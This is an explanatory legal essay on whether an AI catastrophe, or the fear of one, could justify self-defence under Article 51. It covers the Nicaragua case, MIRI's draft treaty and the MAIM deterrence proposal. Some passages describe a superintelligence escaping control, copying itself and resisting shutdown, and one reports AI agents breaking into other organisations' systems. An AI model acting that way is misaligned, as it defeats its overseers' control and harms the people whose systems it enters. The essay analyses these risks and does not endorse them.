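# Whether a feared AI catastrophe can count as an armed attack under Article 51 of the UN Charter

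## Article 51 and the question of an AI accident

Article 51 of the United Nations Charter allows a state to use military force in self-defence without first asking permission. The Charter is the UN's founding treaty, drawn up in 1945 and since joined by almost every state. The right to self-defence applies "if an armed attack occurs", and the usual examples are an army crossing a border or bombers over a city. Some AI researchers fear a different kind of disaster, in which an AI system escapes its makers' control and does great harm in many countries at once, without anyone intending it. If a government saw this happening, or believed it was about to, could it lawfully bomb the data centre where the system was made? The answer depends largely on whether such an accident, or the fear of one, can count as an armed attack.

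### The ban on force and its two exceptions

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter requires members to "refrain in their international relations from the threat or use of force" against another state's territory or political independence, or in any other way that conflicts with the UN's purposes. The words "international relations" limit the ban to what states do to each other. A private company is not a party to the Charter and cannot break Article 2(4) on its own account. The article covers a company's conduct only if that conduct counts as a state's under the legal rules of attribution.

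The ban also covers threats. In an advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice (1996), the UN's principal court, held that if a use of force would be unlawful, declaring a readiness to use that force is unlawful too. So a government that announces it will bomb any company training a certain kind of AI needs a legal ground for the announcement itself.

Bombing a building in another state without that state's consent is clearly a use of force, and it is lawful only if it fits one of two exceptions.

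Article 51 provides an exception to the UN Charter's ban on the use of force by preserving an "inherent right of individual or collective self-defence". In individual self-defence the attacked state, called the victim state, uses force itself, while in collective self-defence other states use force on its behalf and at its request. In both cases the right lasts only until the UN Security Council has taken the measures needed to maintain international peace and security.

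The other exception is force that the Security Council itself orders or authorises. Under Article 39, the Council determines whether there is a "threat to the peace, breach of the peace, or act of aggression". If it finds one, it can take measures short of armed force under Article 41. These include cutting off "telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication", which could be useful against a computer system that has escaped control. If the Council thinks such measures inadequate, Article 42 lets it use air, sea or land forces. Members have agreed, in Article 25, to carry out its decisions.

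Article 39 is worded more loosely than Article 51, since a threat to the peace can exist before any attack. But action under Article 39 needs the votes of nine of the Security Council's fifteen members, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. A state that is party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on settling it peacefully, but not when the Council votes on sanctions or force. A permanent member where the dangerous AI was built could therefore veto action against itself. Self-defence is attractive in large part because it needs no vote.

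### What counts as force, and when force is an armed attack

"Use of force" and "armed attack" are separate terms, and on the usual view "armed attack" is narrower. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, takes armed force to require a weapon of some kind, and then looks at the effects. Physical harm to people or property qualifies with little dispute. So does a cyber operation with physical results, such as one against air traffic control that makes aircraft crash. A growing number of states would also include operations that stop computer networks from working or delete data, if the damage is comparable to that of an ordinary military strike. A few, including Norway, would add digital sabotage of a country's banking system. Buchan thinks this goes too far, because he reads the ban on force as a ban on violence and would leave economic harm to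 other rules.

The International Court of Justice distinguishes an armed attack from less grave uses of force by its scale and effects. Roscini (2026), in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, reports that the United States disagrees and treats any use of force as an armed attack. On the Court's view, a state can suffer unlawful force and still have no right of self-defence under Article 51. This gap matters most for states other than the victim. In its 1986 *Military and Paramilitary Activities* judgment between Nicaragua and the United States, the source of the scale-and-effects test, the Court held that states have no right of collective armed response to acts short of an armed attack. It declined to decide what the injured state itself may do.

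The conditions for self-defence do not depend on the technology involved. In its 1996 opinion the International Court of Justice observed that the Charter's provisions on force "do not refer to specific weapons" and apply whatever weapon a state employs. AI therefore cannot be ruled out merely because it is software, but an exceptionally dangerous technology does not get its own rule either. The Court took account of nuclear weapons' potential to "destroy all civilization and the entire ecosystem of the planet" and still kept the ordinary conditions of self-defence. It did leave some room for the case where a state's very survival is at stake, but Roscini reads that passage as concerning how destructive a defence may be. It does not follow that a danger to survival is enough to give a state the right to self-defence.

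### Conditions on the response

A state that has suffered an armed attack may use force in self-defence only if its response is necessary and proportionate. These conditions are not in Article 51 but come from customary international law, the unwritten law that grows out of what states consistently do and accept as binding. The International Court of Justice treats both as applying to every exercise of the right of self-defence, whatever the means of force.

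Armed force meets the requirement of necessity only if the victim state could not reasonably protect itself without it. Roscini lists alternatives such as negotiation, economic sanctions, police work and cyber defences. The state need not have tried these first if it could reasonably expect them to fail.

Proportionality is more contested. Some writers weigh the damage done by the response against the damage done by the attack. Most weigh the response against its purpose of stopping the attack, and Roscini agrees with them because the first method could leave a state without the only defence that would work. The size of the attack still matters as evidence, since a response far larger than the attack starts to look like punishment. Lawyers also consider the response's duration, reach, targets and weapons. Self-defence does not include punishment after the event, and the Court noted in 1996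 that armed reprisals in peacetime "are considered to be unlawful".

Even a state using proportionate force must follow the separate law on the conduct of hostilities, including the rule against attacking civilian objects. A commercial data centre is presumably a civilian object unless its use makes it a military one.

A state acting in self-defence must also report its measures to the Security Council immediately, and the Council keeps its full authority to intervene. If the Council takes effective measures, Roscini explains, the state's right of self-defence is suspended, much as a citizen's is once the police have taken over.

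For AI, the order of these steps may be the most important thing about them. A state must first establish that there is an armed attack, and only then do necessity and proportionality govern its response. A government could therefore have overwhelming evidence that a data centre was dangerous, and no other way to stop it, and still have no right to self-defence under Article 51 because there was no armed attack.

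### The catastrophe people fear

Developers train modern AI systems on data rather than programming their behaviour line by line, and often cannot explain why a system acts as it does. Buchan gives several reasons why such systems do things their makers did not intend. A system may behave strangely in surroundings unlike those it was trained on. It may keep learning and pick up behaviour nobody planned. Outsiders may corrupt its data or trick it into mistaking one object for another.

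Any complicated machine might have such faults. The larger fear is of a machine that is also very capable. Superintelligence means AI that is much better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Such a system, pursuing an aim its makers never intended, might copy itself onto other computers, resist being switched off, and do irreversible damage. Experts disagree a good deal about how likely this is, but the legal question arises even if only one government believes the danger is real. Smaller escapes have already happened. In 2026, AI agents belonging to the American company OpenAI broke into the systems of another firm, Hugging Face, and one got into an Australian government system.

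Legal writing on AI and the use of force has mostly not addressed accidents at private companies. Buchan's examples involve machines that a state deploys, such as a drone with faulty face recognition that kills a civilian instead of the terrorist it was sent to find. International Law Studies' *Artificial Intelligence, War, and International Law* (2026), which includes his article and Roscini's, covers targeting, naval operations, biometrics and criminal liability, but no title in the collection refers to an accident at a private company.

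An accident of that kind has little in common with an invasion. Nobody orders it, and it may begin in an office where everyone is trying to build a useful product, with no government involved except as a distant regulator. The harm has no particular target and may fall as heavily on the host state (the state where the developer or its computers are located) as on anyone else. Unlike an invading government, the host government may be another victim, and it is quite possibly the one best placed to shut the system down.

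### A standing example

Suppose that a private company in State A is developing an AI system, and that things go wrong in three stages.

- Stage 1: the company trains a system that serious experts fear. The system is still in the company's data centre and has harmed nobody.
- Stage 2: the system is running outside the company's control on servers in several states. It has still done no harm.
- Stage 3: the system's activity disables hospitals and power grids in forty states, and people die.

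State B might consider bombing the data centre in State A at any of the three stages, and its legal position may differ at each. Each word of the condition in Article 51 raises a difficulty.

1. Was there an attack? In ordinary speech an attack is something that somebody does to somebody else, usually on purpose. Most scholars who write on Article 2(4), according to Buchan, think that even a use of force has to be intentional, and he argues that they are wrong. In the example no human being wanted the hospitals to fail.

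2. Was it armed? The deaths at stage 3 are as real as deaths from bombing. But there are no soldiers or explosives, and the company built its system as a product. Somebody has to decide whether software that nobody made as a weapon can be one.

3. Who made it? The candidates are the company, State A, the states where the servers stand, the AI system itself, and nobody at all. Article 51 has no words identifying the attacker, and lawyers have argued for years over whether it must be a state.

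4. Against whom? The text requires an attack "against a Member of the United Nations". Forty states have suffered, and none of them was singled out. If State B is not one of the forty, it would be claiming to act in collective self-defence and would need a request from a state that is.

5. Has it occurred? At stage 3 something certainly has. At stage 2 there is an escape without damage, and at stage 1 there is only a prediction. Roscini distinguishes an attack that is imminent, meaning unavoidable and so close that no time remains for anything except force, from one that is merely possible. Several scholars would allow self-defence against an imminent attack, though the point remains in dispute. He finds no basis in the text of Article 51, or in the general practice of states, for force against a merely possible one.

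If State B got past all five, it would still have to justify this bombing. From stage 2 onwards the system is running in several countries, so State B would need reason to think that destroying one building in State A would stop it, and that asking State A to shut the building down would not work just as well.

A state that failed on any of the five could not rely on Article 51. It could instead go to the Security Council and argue that there is a threat to the peace. It might also plead necessity, which excuses breaking an international obligation to avert a grave and imminent peril. This plea is separate from the necessity requirement that limits self-defence. It looks promising for an accident because it does not require an attacker, but whether it can ever excuse the use of force is a separate question.

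## A draft treaty that claims self-defence against superintelligence

In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California, published a model treaty that invokes Article 51 in its plan for striking AI facilities. The treaty appeared online alongside *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Countries that joined would promise not to build superintelligence and to stop anyone on their territory from building it. Article XII, "Protective Actions", sets out what they could do about anyone who tried, up to military strikes.

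The treaty has no legal force. MIRI's technical governance team drafted it, and in *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* they describe themselves as "not well-versed in international law" and expect experts to rework the text. It would be unfair to read it as a legal brief, but a frightened government might well make the self-defence argument it contains.

### What Article XII permits

MIRI defines superintelligence as any AI that could plan and successfully carry out the destruction of humanity. MIRI's *Article XII* states that developing such a system "anywhere on earth" would threaten every party to the treaty, and it cites Article 51 and "longstanding precedent" for a right of self-defence. Its key claim is that self-defence may require pre-emptive action to stop the development of superintelligence, because of the "scale and speed" of the threat.

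MIRI's phrase resembles "scale and effects", which the International Court of Justice uses to assess what force has done, but it describes harm that has not happened and how little time there would be to respond.

A party may act when it has credible evidence that a state "or other actor" is conducting, or "imminently intends to conduct", activities aimed at superintelligence that break the treaty's limits. It may act without prior permission, even against a target in a country that never joined the treaty. It may sabotage the project by cyber operations, seize clusters of AI chips, destroy hardware by military action, or physically disable particular facilities. The treaty covers any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of a later draft compares to the equipment of a well-funded university laboratory.

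The draft treaty also limits Protective Actions, and some of the limits follow the customary conditions on self-defence. The actions must be necessary and proportionate, and a party should use them only as a last resort, after steps such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. The party must minimise harm to civilians "wherever practical" and may not use the action as a pretext for regime change or taking territory. It must also publish a statement of what it is attacking, why, and what would make it stop, and it must stop once the threat is gone. An Executive Council of treaty members reviews each action afterwards.

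Article XII omits two of the Charter's limits on self-defence, the duty to report to the Security Council and the rule that self-defence gives way once the Council has acted. It mentions the Council only in the list of gentler steps to try first, and even those steps are not required in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". The drafters justify pre-emption by the speed of the threat, so a government that agreed with them could presumably call almost any case time-sensitive.

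### What the later drafts keep

In November 2025, the same team published a revised version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It repeats the passage that appeals to Article 51 and extends it to pre-emptive action, changing only the spelling of "defence". Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026), all of MIRI, published the proposal under the same title in conference proceedings in July 2026.

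MIRI's May 2026 summary doesn't mention Article 51. It refers instead to an existing "right of states" to carry out narrow operations against facilities developing superintelligence, and cites Chapter VII of the Charter, which covers the Security Council's powers, as a precedent for lawful military action. MIRI probably omitted Article 51 more for brevity than because it had changed its mind, as the summary condenses over fifty pages into a short post. Chapter VII is an odd precedent for Article XII, because it gives the power to act to the Council, whereas Article XII gives it to each state separately.

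The revision changed who reviews a strike. In the book's treaty, the Executive Council has fifteen members and decides by majority, and the Security Council's five permanent members have seats but no veto. In the later draft, the council consists at first of the United States and China, and acts by unanimous consensus. It seems the council could then find that an American strike had been unnecessary only if the United States agreed.

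### The argument in its strongest form

The drafters do not set their reasoning out step by step. A sympathetic lawyer might do it for them as follows.

1. Anyone who builds a superintelligence by present methods will very probably lose control of it, and it will then kill everyone.
2. Killing on that scale is an armed attack.
3. Whoever builds the system is the author of that attack.
4. Everyone would die, so every state is a victim and may defend itself.
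5. Once the superintelligence exists, no defence will work. Force can help only while people are still building it.
6. A right of self-defence that begins only when defence has become impossible is worthless, and the Charter cannot have meant to preserve a worthless right.
7. So a state may use necessary and proportionate force against the building of a superintelligence.

This is a serious argument, and premise 6 is its best part. Article 51 preserves an "inherent" right, and it would be strange to read it as requiring a state to let itself be destroyed before it may act. Telling governments to wait for better evidence does not easily answer the argument, because if premise 5 is right, conclusive evidence would arrive together with the catastrophe.

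Premise 1 is a prediction about technology, and experts disagree about it. Even if it is true, the legal conclusion depends on four further claims: that the danger is an attack, that someone is responsible for the attack, that every state is its victim, and that it is imminent enough to justify self-defence.

### Whether the danger is an attack

Premise 2 infers what kind of event the catastrophe would be from how bad its outcome would be. A note in MIRI's *Article I* makes the same inference when it compares the danger from a single superintelligence built outside the treaty to that of "a mass thermonuclear exchange". The death tolls may be comparable, but a nuclear exchange is an armed attack because someone fires missiles at someone else, and it would still be one if most of the missiles missed.

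A laboratory in State A might study a virus that could kill millions of people in State B if it leaked, and State B would have no defence after the leak. Premises 5 and 6 fit this case about as well as they fit AI. Yet most lawyers would presumably call the leak an accident for which State A might owe compensation, rather than an attack by State A. If the argument justifies striking the data centre, it seems to justify striking the laboratory too, along with facilities in any other industry whose worst accident would suddenly harm people in another state.

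Premise 6 cannot fill this gap, because it concerns when a state may respond to an attack and assumes that an attack is coming. A right to respond to attacks still has value even if it does not cover accidents, just as fire insurance has value even though it does not cover floods.

### Whether it has an author

The drafters write "a State or other actor" and so avoid having to say whether a company's conduct counts as its government's. This is not obviously a mistake, because Article 51 does not name the attacker either. The harder problem is that premise 3 does not distinguish between who builds the machine and who or what does the killing. MIRI itself says that the builders want a useful product and the machine does something else.

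Carayannis and Draper distinguish a state that uses a superintelligence to fight for global domination from a superintelligence that makes war on its own behalf. In the first case, the state is an attacker in the ordinary sense, whatever the weapon. MIRI's argument concerns the second case, in which a superintelligence acts without anyone's direction.

If a developer breaks the training limits without authorisation, the treaty requires the parties to assume that the developer aims to create superintelligence. This presumption makes it easier to show that a project breaks the treaty, but it doesn't establish hostile intent, because a developer can want to build superintelligence without wanting anyone to die. The drafters also say that the treaty must prevent superintelligence "from being made accidentally".

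MIRI's defenders can reasonably reply that a company would be reckless with everyone's life, not merely unlucky, if it had heard the warnings, knew that a treaty banned its project and went ahead anyway. If Buchan is right that a use of force need not be intentional, recklessness might be enough for the mental part of an attack. But it would still not show that the company, or the government that failed to stop it, had used armed force against another state.

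### Whether every state is a victim

Premise 4 is less far-fetched than premise 2, although it sounds like rhetoric. Article 51 requires an attack "against a Member of the United Nations", and something that would kill everyone would kill the people of every member. Whether a state must have been singled out depends on the Court's case law on who counts as a victim.

The premise has uncomfortable consequences. If every state is a victim, State B acts in individual self-defence and needs no request from another state. Nearly 200 governments would each have the right to judge the evidence and bomb the data centre, and some would judge badly. States outside the treaty would also have this right, and they could use it against the treaty's members without having accepted Article XII's limits. State A would be a victim too, since its people would die with the rest, but it would also be the state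 that is bombed.

### Whether it is close enough

Article XII applies the word "imminently" to the intention to carry out forbidden development. That is the wrong event for self-defence, because lawyers who accept it before an attack begins ask whether the *attack* is imminent. In the standing example, Article XII would allow State B to strike at stage 1, when the system has harmed nobody, or earlier, when the company is only about to start training.

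The later draft forbids any training run of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic steps of arithmetic by which developers measure the size of a run. According to an estimate that MIRI cites, by 2025 about 30 models had been trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, at least ten times the limit, and none of them destroyed humanity. A safety rule should have a wide margin here, because nobody knows where the point of no return lies and better methods keep lowering the amount of computing that a dangerous system would need. But the margin also makes a breach weak evidence that a catastrophe is coming, and even weaker evidence that one is imminent.

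The remaining premise, premise 5, is that having a last chance to act can replace the requirement that an attack be close in time. Governments have argued about this for decades over nuclear reactors, and the drafters rely on some of the same history. Their commentary lists the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. In these examples, states used sabotage or force against weapons programmes, not in response to a feared accident. The examples support a legal right only so far as other states accepted them as lawful, and the commentary does not discuss whether they did.

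### A promise that self-defence would not need

Near the end of Article XII, the parties promise not to treat measured Protective Actions as provocative or respond to them with reprisals or sanctions. They also agree that such actions are not "an act of aggression" and do not justify using force in return.

Most of these provisions would be unnecessary if Article 51 already covered the strikes, because lawful self-defence is not aggression and gives the state it targets no right to respond with force. The treaty's second paragraph would also not need to "authorize" Protective Actions if every party already had the right to take them. The drafters seem to have wanted the consent of the states that might be struck, rather than relying on Article 51 alone.

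The claim may also have a more innocent explanation, since treaties often repeat existing law to prevent disputes. MIRI argues in its commentary that the threat of force deters better when everyone knows about it in advance. But the treaty would bind only the states that joined it. MIRI has argued that an agreement can work without worldwide membership, because a coalition that controls advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing can deter and detect projects elsewhere. If the coalition bombed a data centre in a country that had never joined, it could not rely on that country's consent and would have to justify the strike as self-defence alone.

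### Sabotage without a legal argument

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes similar strikes without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They outline a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), modelled on nuclear deterrence, in which any state that races for AI dominance can expect its rivals to disable the project. The rivals would begin with spying and covert sabotage, then launch open cyberattacks, and physically attack data centres only as a last resort, though the paper calls physical attacks "likely unnecessary".

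Their reasoning overlaps with MIRI's. A state that builds a superintelligence could lose control of it and endanger every other state, or keep control and dominate its rivals. Article XII does not cover the second danger, which is a little closer to an armed attack under Article 51 because a government might deliberately turn the system on its enemies. At the time of the sabotage, however, that government would only have acquired the means to attack.

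The paper's chapter on deterrence offers no legal basis for any of this and does not mention the Charter or self-defence. It argues by prediction that states will act because they care about survival. Hendrycks and colleagues call the sabotage "preventive", a word that a government lawyer would try hard to avoid because it suggests that the danger is still some way off. Article XII calls for credible evidence, whereas under MAIM a state can expect an attack if any rival *believes* that its project poses an unacceptable risk.

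MAIM also raises a legal problem before any attack takes place. Deterrence works only if each side knows that the other is ready to strike, so the paper calls for making that readiness common knowledge. But the Charter bans threats of force as well as its use, so states can lawfully threaten to bomb a data centre only if they would have a legal ground for bombing it.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy restates MAIM as three claims: China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, China will attack American AI projects to prevent this, and the United States will back down. Delaney gives these claims probabilities of about 70, 60 and 60 per cent, or roughly 25 per cent for all three. One reason given for doubting the second claim is that physical strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects fall far outside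 current international norms, whereas cyberattacks have become normal. Delaney also notes that accepted strategic thinking can change quickly. The law could change with it, since customary law develops from what states do, but other states would have to accept the strikes as lawful, not merely tolerate them.

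## Nicaragua v. United States: what an armed attack is and who may say it happened

Most legal argument about the meaning of "armed attack" starts from a case that Nicaragua brought against the United States in 1984. The Sandinistas, a left-wing movement, had taken power in Nicaragua in 1979. The United States accused the new government of sending weapons to rebels in nearby El Salvador, and in 1981 it began to support the contras, an armed group fighting the Sandinistas. Early in 1984 the United States also laid mines in Nicaraguan waters and attacked ports, oil installations and a naval base.

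The United States argued that Nicaragua had attacked El Salvador, Honduras and Costa Rica, and that helping them was collective self-defence. The International Court of Justice (1986) rejected this defence by twelve votes to three. Its *Summaries of Judgments, Advisory Opinions and Orders* list the votes judge by judge.

The United States took no part in the hearings on the merits, so the judges had to test its claim without its help. Its acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction also excluded many disputes under multilateral treaties, so the judges applied customary law instead of the Charter. The difference is limited, because both governments agreed that custom and the Charter match in essentials on the use of force, and the Court said its main ruling on collective force held under both.

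### How grave the force must be

The Charter does not define an armed attack. In paragraph 191 of its judgment, the Court reserved the term for the gravest forms of force, and in paragraph 195 it gave examples. An army crossing a border is an armed attack. So is sending armed bands into another country, if the operation's "scale and effects" would have made it an armed attack had regular soldiers carried it out. A "mere frontier incident" is not an armed attack, and neither is giving rebels weapons or logistical support. Elsewhere in the judgment, the Court said that paying rebels is not even a use of force, although it is unlawful interference in another state's affairs.

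| What a state does | How the Court classed it |
|---|---|
| Gives money to rebels in another state | Unlawful intervention, but not in itself a use of force |
| Arms and trains the rebels | Can be a use of force, but not an armed attack |
| Sends armed bands for a minor clash at the border | Frontier incident, short of an armed attack |
| Sends armed bands on the scale of a regular military attack | Armed attack |

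This ranking depends on how closely the state is involved in the violence as well as on how much damage follows. A large shipment of rifles may well lead to more deaths than a raid by an armed band. Yet the Court held that the arms shipments to El Salvador would not have been an armed attack even at their peak, and even if Nicaragua's government had been behind them. The Court used the phrase "scale and effects" to grade operations that a state had sent, so the phrase gives little support to the argument, which a lawyer could draw from MIRI's treaty, that a sufficiently terrible outcome must be an armed attack.

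The Court's comparison with regular soldiers gives State B's lawyers an argument. If State A's armed forces had switched off hospitals and power grids in forty countries, killing people, many governments would call that an armed attack. The lawyers could argue that stage 3 is also an armed attack because its scale and effects are the same. But the Court's comparison only replaces irregular fighters with regular ones. A state must still have sent them, and at stage 3 nobody sent the system anywhere.

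State A has also done less than the Court was willing to assume Nicaragua had done, which was to supply weapons to people who it knew would fire them at a neighbour. State A only let a company build a product. If knowingly arming a rebellion is not an armed attack, it is hard to see how careless regulation could be one. A separate question is whether State A had the "effective control" over the company that would make the company's acts its own.

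The judgment is less clear about small harms that add up. The Court found Nicaragua responsible for several incursions into Honduras and Costa Rica between 1982 and 1984, but it knew too little about their circumstances and possible motives to say whether they amounted "singly or collectively" to an armed attack. An escaped AI system might close one clinic in each of forty countries. The judgment does not settle whether each government could count the other thirty-nine closures towards the threshold for an armed attack on itself, though it would be odd if a state could become the victim of an armed attack through injuries to other states.

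### The victim speaks first

The Court then held that the victim state must itself form and declare the view that an armed attack has taken place. Another state may not exercise collective self-defence "on the basis of its own assessment of the situation". In addition to the declaration, the Court required the victim to ask for help.

The judges relied mainly on a regional treaty for the requirement that the attacked state request help. American states signed this treaty, the Inter-American Treaty of Reciprocal Assistance, at Rio de Janeiro in 1947. Its parties agree that an armed attack on one American state shall count as an attack on all of them. Even so, each party decides what immediate help to give "on the request of the State or States directly attacked". The judges concluded that general customary law also has no rule allowing collective self-defence without a request.

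A state's declaration that it is under attack does not prove that an armed attack occurred, however. The Court said it had to find for itself that Nicaragua had attacked one of its neighbours before it could accept the American defence. A government that makes such a declaration has therefore met a condition for receiving help, but a court may still find that there was no armed attack.

El Salvador's conduct considerably weakened the American case. The United States began its activities against Nicaragua in 1981. In April 1984, El Salvador's representative complained to the Security Council of open foreign intervention by Nicaragua, but did not call it an armed attack or mention having asked the United States for collective self-defence. El Salvador did not mention such a request in its letter to the Court that month either. It first said publicly on 15 August 1984, when it tried to join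 the case, that it had been a victim of aggression since at least 1980 and had asked for American help on various dates.

Honduras accused Nicaragua of aggression in the Security Council, but it did not say that it had asked for American help, and it wanted Central American states to settle the matter among themselves. Costa Rica stressed its neutrality and accused no one of an armed attack. The United States had never reported its measures to the Council as self-defence, although it had argued in an earlier dispute that failing to report contradicts a claim of self-defence. The International Court of Justice drew "no strict legal conclusion" from El Salvador's dates but treated them as evidence. In its view, the states concerned had not behaved as though there were an armed attack when Nicaragua's alleged activities were at their height.

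This way of judging a claim would suit an AI catastrophe rather well. Suppose the hospitals fail, and for three weeks governments call it an accident, send engineers to State A and ask the company for technical advice. If State B then bombs the data centre and some of those governments announce that they had been under armed attack all along, a court would look at what they did during those three weeks.

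### Two dissenting judges

Sir Robert Jennings, the British judge, thought the Court had no jurisdiction to rule on self-defence in this case, but he addressed it anyway in his dissent (International Court of Justice, 1986). He agreed that supplying arms alone is not an armed attack, but thought that supplying them together with logistical and "other support" could amount to one. He found it hard to say what, short of an attack by a state's own forces, would count as an armed attack under the majority's rule.

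This reflected a more general worry. The Charter's drafters had expected the United Nations to deploy its own forces against aggressors, but that never happened. Jennings called a narrow definition of armed attack dangerous because it leaves many cases in which a state suffers force, may not respond with force, and gets no help from UN forces.

His point is probably the most respectable legal support for the claim that the right of self-defence must not be useless when states most need it. But it offers little support in the case of the data centre, because all his examples are of deliberate hostility, such as destabilising a government or encouraging rebels. He wanted to narrow the gap between force and armed attack, and a company's accident may not be force at all.

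The American judge, Stephen Schwebel, disagreed with the majority about both the facts and the law. In *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Schwebel* (1986), he argued that Nicaragua had helped to organise, train, arm and command the Salvadoran rebels, and that this was legally equivalent to an armed attack. He pointed to a military airfield at Papalonal, near Nicaragua's capital, from which aircraft had carried arms to the rebels for months. He found it impossible to believe that these flights had taken place without the Nicaraguan government's knowledge or help.

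On the law, Schwebel used Nicaragua's own written argument against it. Nicaragua had collected authorities to show that a state which uses armed bands against another state uses force itself, and had applied them to American support for the contras. Schwebel replied that they fitted Nicaragua's conduct in El Salvador just as well. His reply is fair, but several of the authorities he quotes at this point concern the *use of force* rather than armed attack, and the majority accepted that arming rebels may be a use of force. The British lawyer Ian Brownlie does write of an armed attack in one of the quoted passages, but he means a coordinated campaign by powerful bands with the obvious complicity of a government.

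State B would gain little even if Schwebel was right. His wider definition covers governments that take part in someone else's war. In State A's case there is no such war, and its government presumably neither expects nor wants its own hospitals to fail along with everyone else's.

### What states have asked for

Both dissenters objected to the formality of the rules on declaration and request. Jennings accepted that the victim must really need help and want it, but thought it sometimes unrealistic to expect official announcements of this. James Green, a British professor of international law, adds in *The 'additional' criteria for collective self-defence* that the Court produced almost no evidence for either requirement and left it unclear whether failing to meet them defeats a claim or only weakens it. After comparing both requirements with what states have done since 1945, he concludes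 that the law requires a request but not a separate declaration.

Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990 supports him on both points. Kuwait repeatedly asked for military aid, and the United States and Britain cited its requests to justify their action. Cuba, which opposed the action, wrongly claimed that nobody had made a request, so it too accepted that one was required. Kuwait also told the Security Council that it had suffered an armed invasion, which is close to the formal declaration the Court had described four years earlier. None of the states that aided Kuwait or debated the matter referred to this declaration.

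In 2014 Iraq asked for help against Islamic State, an armed group that held territory in both Iraq and Syria. Belgium, Australia, Norway, Britain and others relied on Iraq's request when they used force in Syria, and did not mention a declaration. Syria protested that only a request from Syria, not Iraq, could justify force on Syrian territory. Russia also argued that the intervention needed Syria's permission.

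State A could make the same protest. Suppose State C, one of the forty states with failing hospitals, asks State B for help. If State C has suffered an armed attack, its request can cover State B's use of force on State C's behalf. But the request does not supply the consent of State A, where the bombs would fall. Whether a victim needs that consent when the attacker is a private group is disputed, but the practice on Syria suggests that a host state will at least insist on it.

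An older case from Green's survey comes closer to unwanted help. In 1968 the Soviet Union and its allies sent troops into Czechoslovakia, saying they were acting in collective self-defence at its request. Czechoslovakia's foreign ministry, with the president's endorsement, called the intervention an illegal occupation. The United States, Canada and Denmark rejected the Soviet argument because the supposed request had not come from the country's legitimate representatives. If State B announced that it was bombing State A to protect it, State A's government could answer in much the same way.

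Support for the bombing from others in State A, such as an opposition party or a group of the company's frightened engineers, would not help State B's legal case. In the Nicaragua case, the Court observed that little would remain of the rule against intervention if an opposition, like a government, could invite foreign forces in. Green (2024), in *The Issuer of a Collective Self-Defence Request*, likewise says the request must come from the attacked state, and it must come before the help.

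States have good reason to be strict about the request, which is meant to stop a state from appointing itself as a rescuer. Claims of collective self-defence have become much more common in recent years, according to the University of Westminster's *Rethinking Collective Self-Defence in International Law* (2026). Russia made one, which Green calls spurious, for its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

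### If everyone is a victim

The Nicaragua case involved an alleged attacker, three alleged victims and an outsider. There may be no outsider in the AI case, because MIRI's argument depends on a reading in which every state is a victim in its own right. On that reading, the rules that a victim must declare itself attacked and request help do not apply.

Jennings's dissent gives this reading some support. He disliked "vicarious defence" by a state that has suffered nothing itself, and thought that a state helping in collective self-defence must to some extent be defending itself. State B would plainly be doing that at stage 3 if the system was spreading. But Jennings required this in addition to the victim's need and wish for help, and according to Green, only a minority now see collective self-defence as an extension of individual self-defence.

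The parties to the Rio treaty agreed that an attack on one was an attack on all, but they still required the state *directly* attacked to request help. If that express agreement did not make every party an individual victim, a government's statement that a disaster threatens all of humanity is unlikely to make every state one.

At stage 3, however, people have died in each of the forty states, so none of them needs a legal fiction. If the event is an armed attack and has an author, each can claim to be a victim in its own right and needs no request from another state, subject to any rule that an attack must be aimed at the state that complains of it. A state that the system has not reached would still need a request from one of the forty, unless it could argue that an attack on itself was imminent.

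The reading becomes strange when State B proposes to bomb State A, which is itself one of the forty. The Court described collective self-defence as force against a state *because that state has committed a wrongful act of force*. A state can be hurt by its own attack, as when an army releases poison gas at an enemy and the wind blows it back over the army's own trenches, but State A released nothing at anyone. Its government is entitled, like any victim, to refuse State B's help.

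State A also does not need Article 51 to act inside its own borders, because it can send the police to the data centre. If it needs help, it can invite State B to send engineers or even aircraft. Its consent would make the operation lawful without anyone having to call the accident an attack, so State B should seek that consent first.

### A duty owed to everyone

The other reading starts from what State A has done wrong. A state owes some obligations, called *erga omnes* ("towards all"), to the whole international community. The usual examples include the bans on aggression, genocide and slavery. On this view, an AI catastrophe that harms everybody may be a breach of such an obligation, and there is no need to say that State A has attacked each state.

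The relevant duty would be due diligence, which requires a state to take reasonable care that activities on its territory do not seriously harm other states. In its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the Court treated the duty to prevent serious harm to the climate system from greenhouse gases as one that states owe to all. It has not held the same about AI, although the argument is easy to imagine. State A would still have to be at fault. If it supervised the company properly and the system escaped anyway, it may have broken no duty.

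In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out what other states may do when one state breaches international law. Three of its articles on state responsibility are relevant here.

- Article 42 defines an injured state. When a state breaks an obligation that it owes to everyone, another state counts as injured if the breach specially affects it, or if the breach radically changes every other state's position as regards continuing to perform the obligation. The Commission's example of a specially affected state is one whose beaches are fouled by pollution of the high seas. The forty states fit this description well.

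- Article 48 lets states that are not injured respond too. Any of them may demand that State A stop the breach and promise not to repeat it, and may claim reparation for the benefit of those who suffered.

- Article 54 deals with measures that uninjured states might take if State A ignores them. An injured state may use countermeasures, which means breaking one of its own obligations to State A, such as a trade agreement, in order to put pressure on it. The Commission found too little practice to say whether uninjured states may do this, so Article 54 only preserves whatever "lawful measures" they may have.

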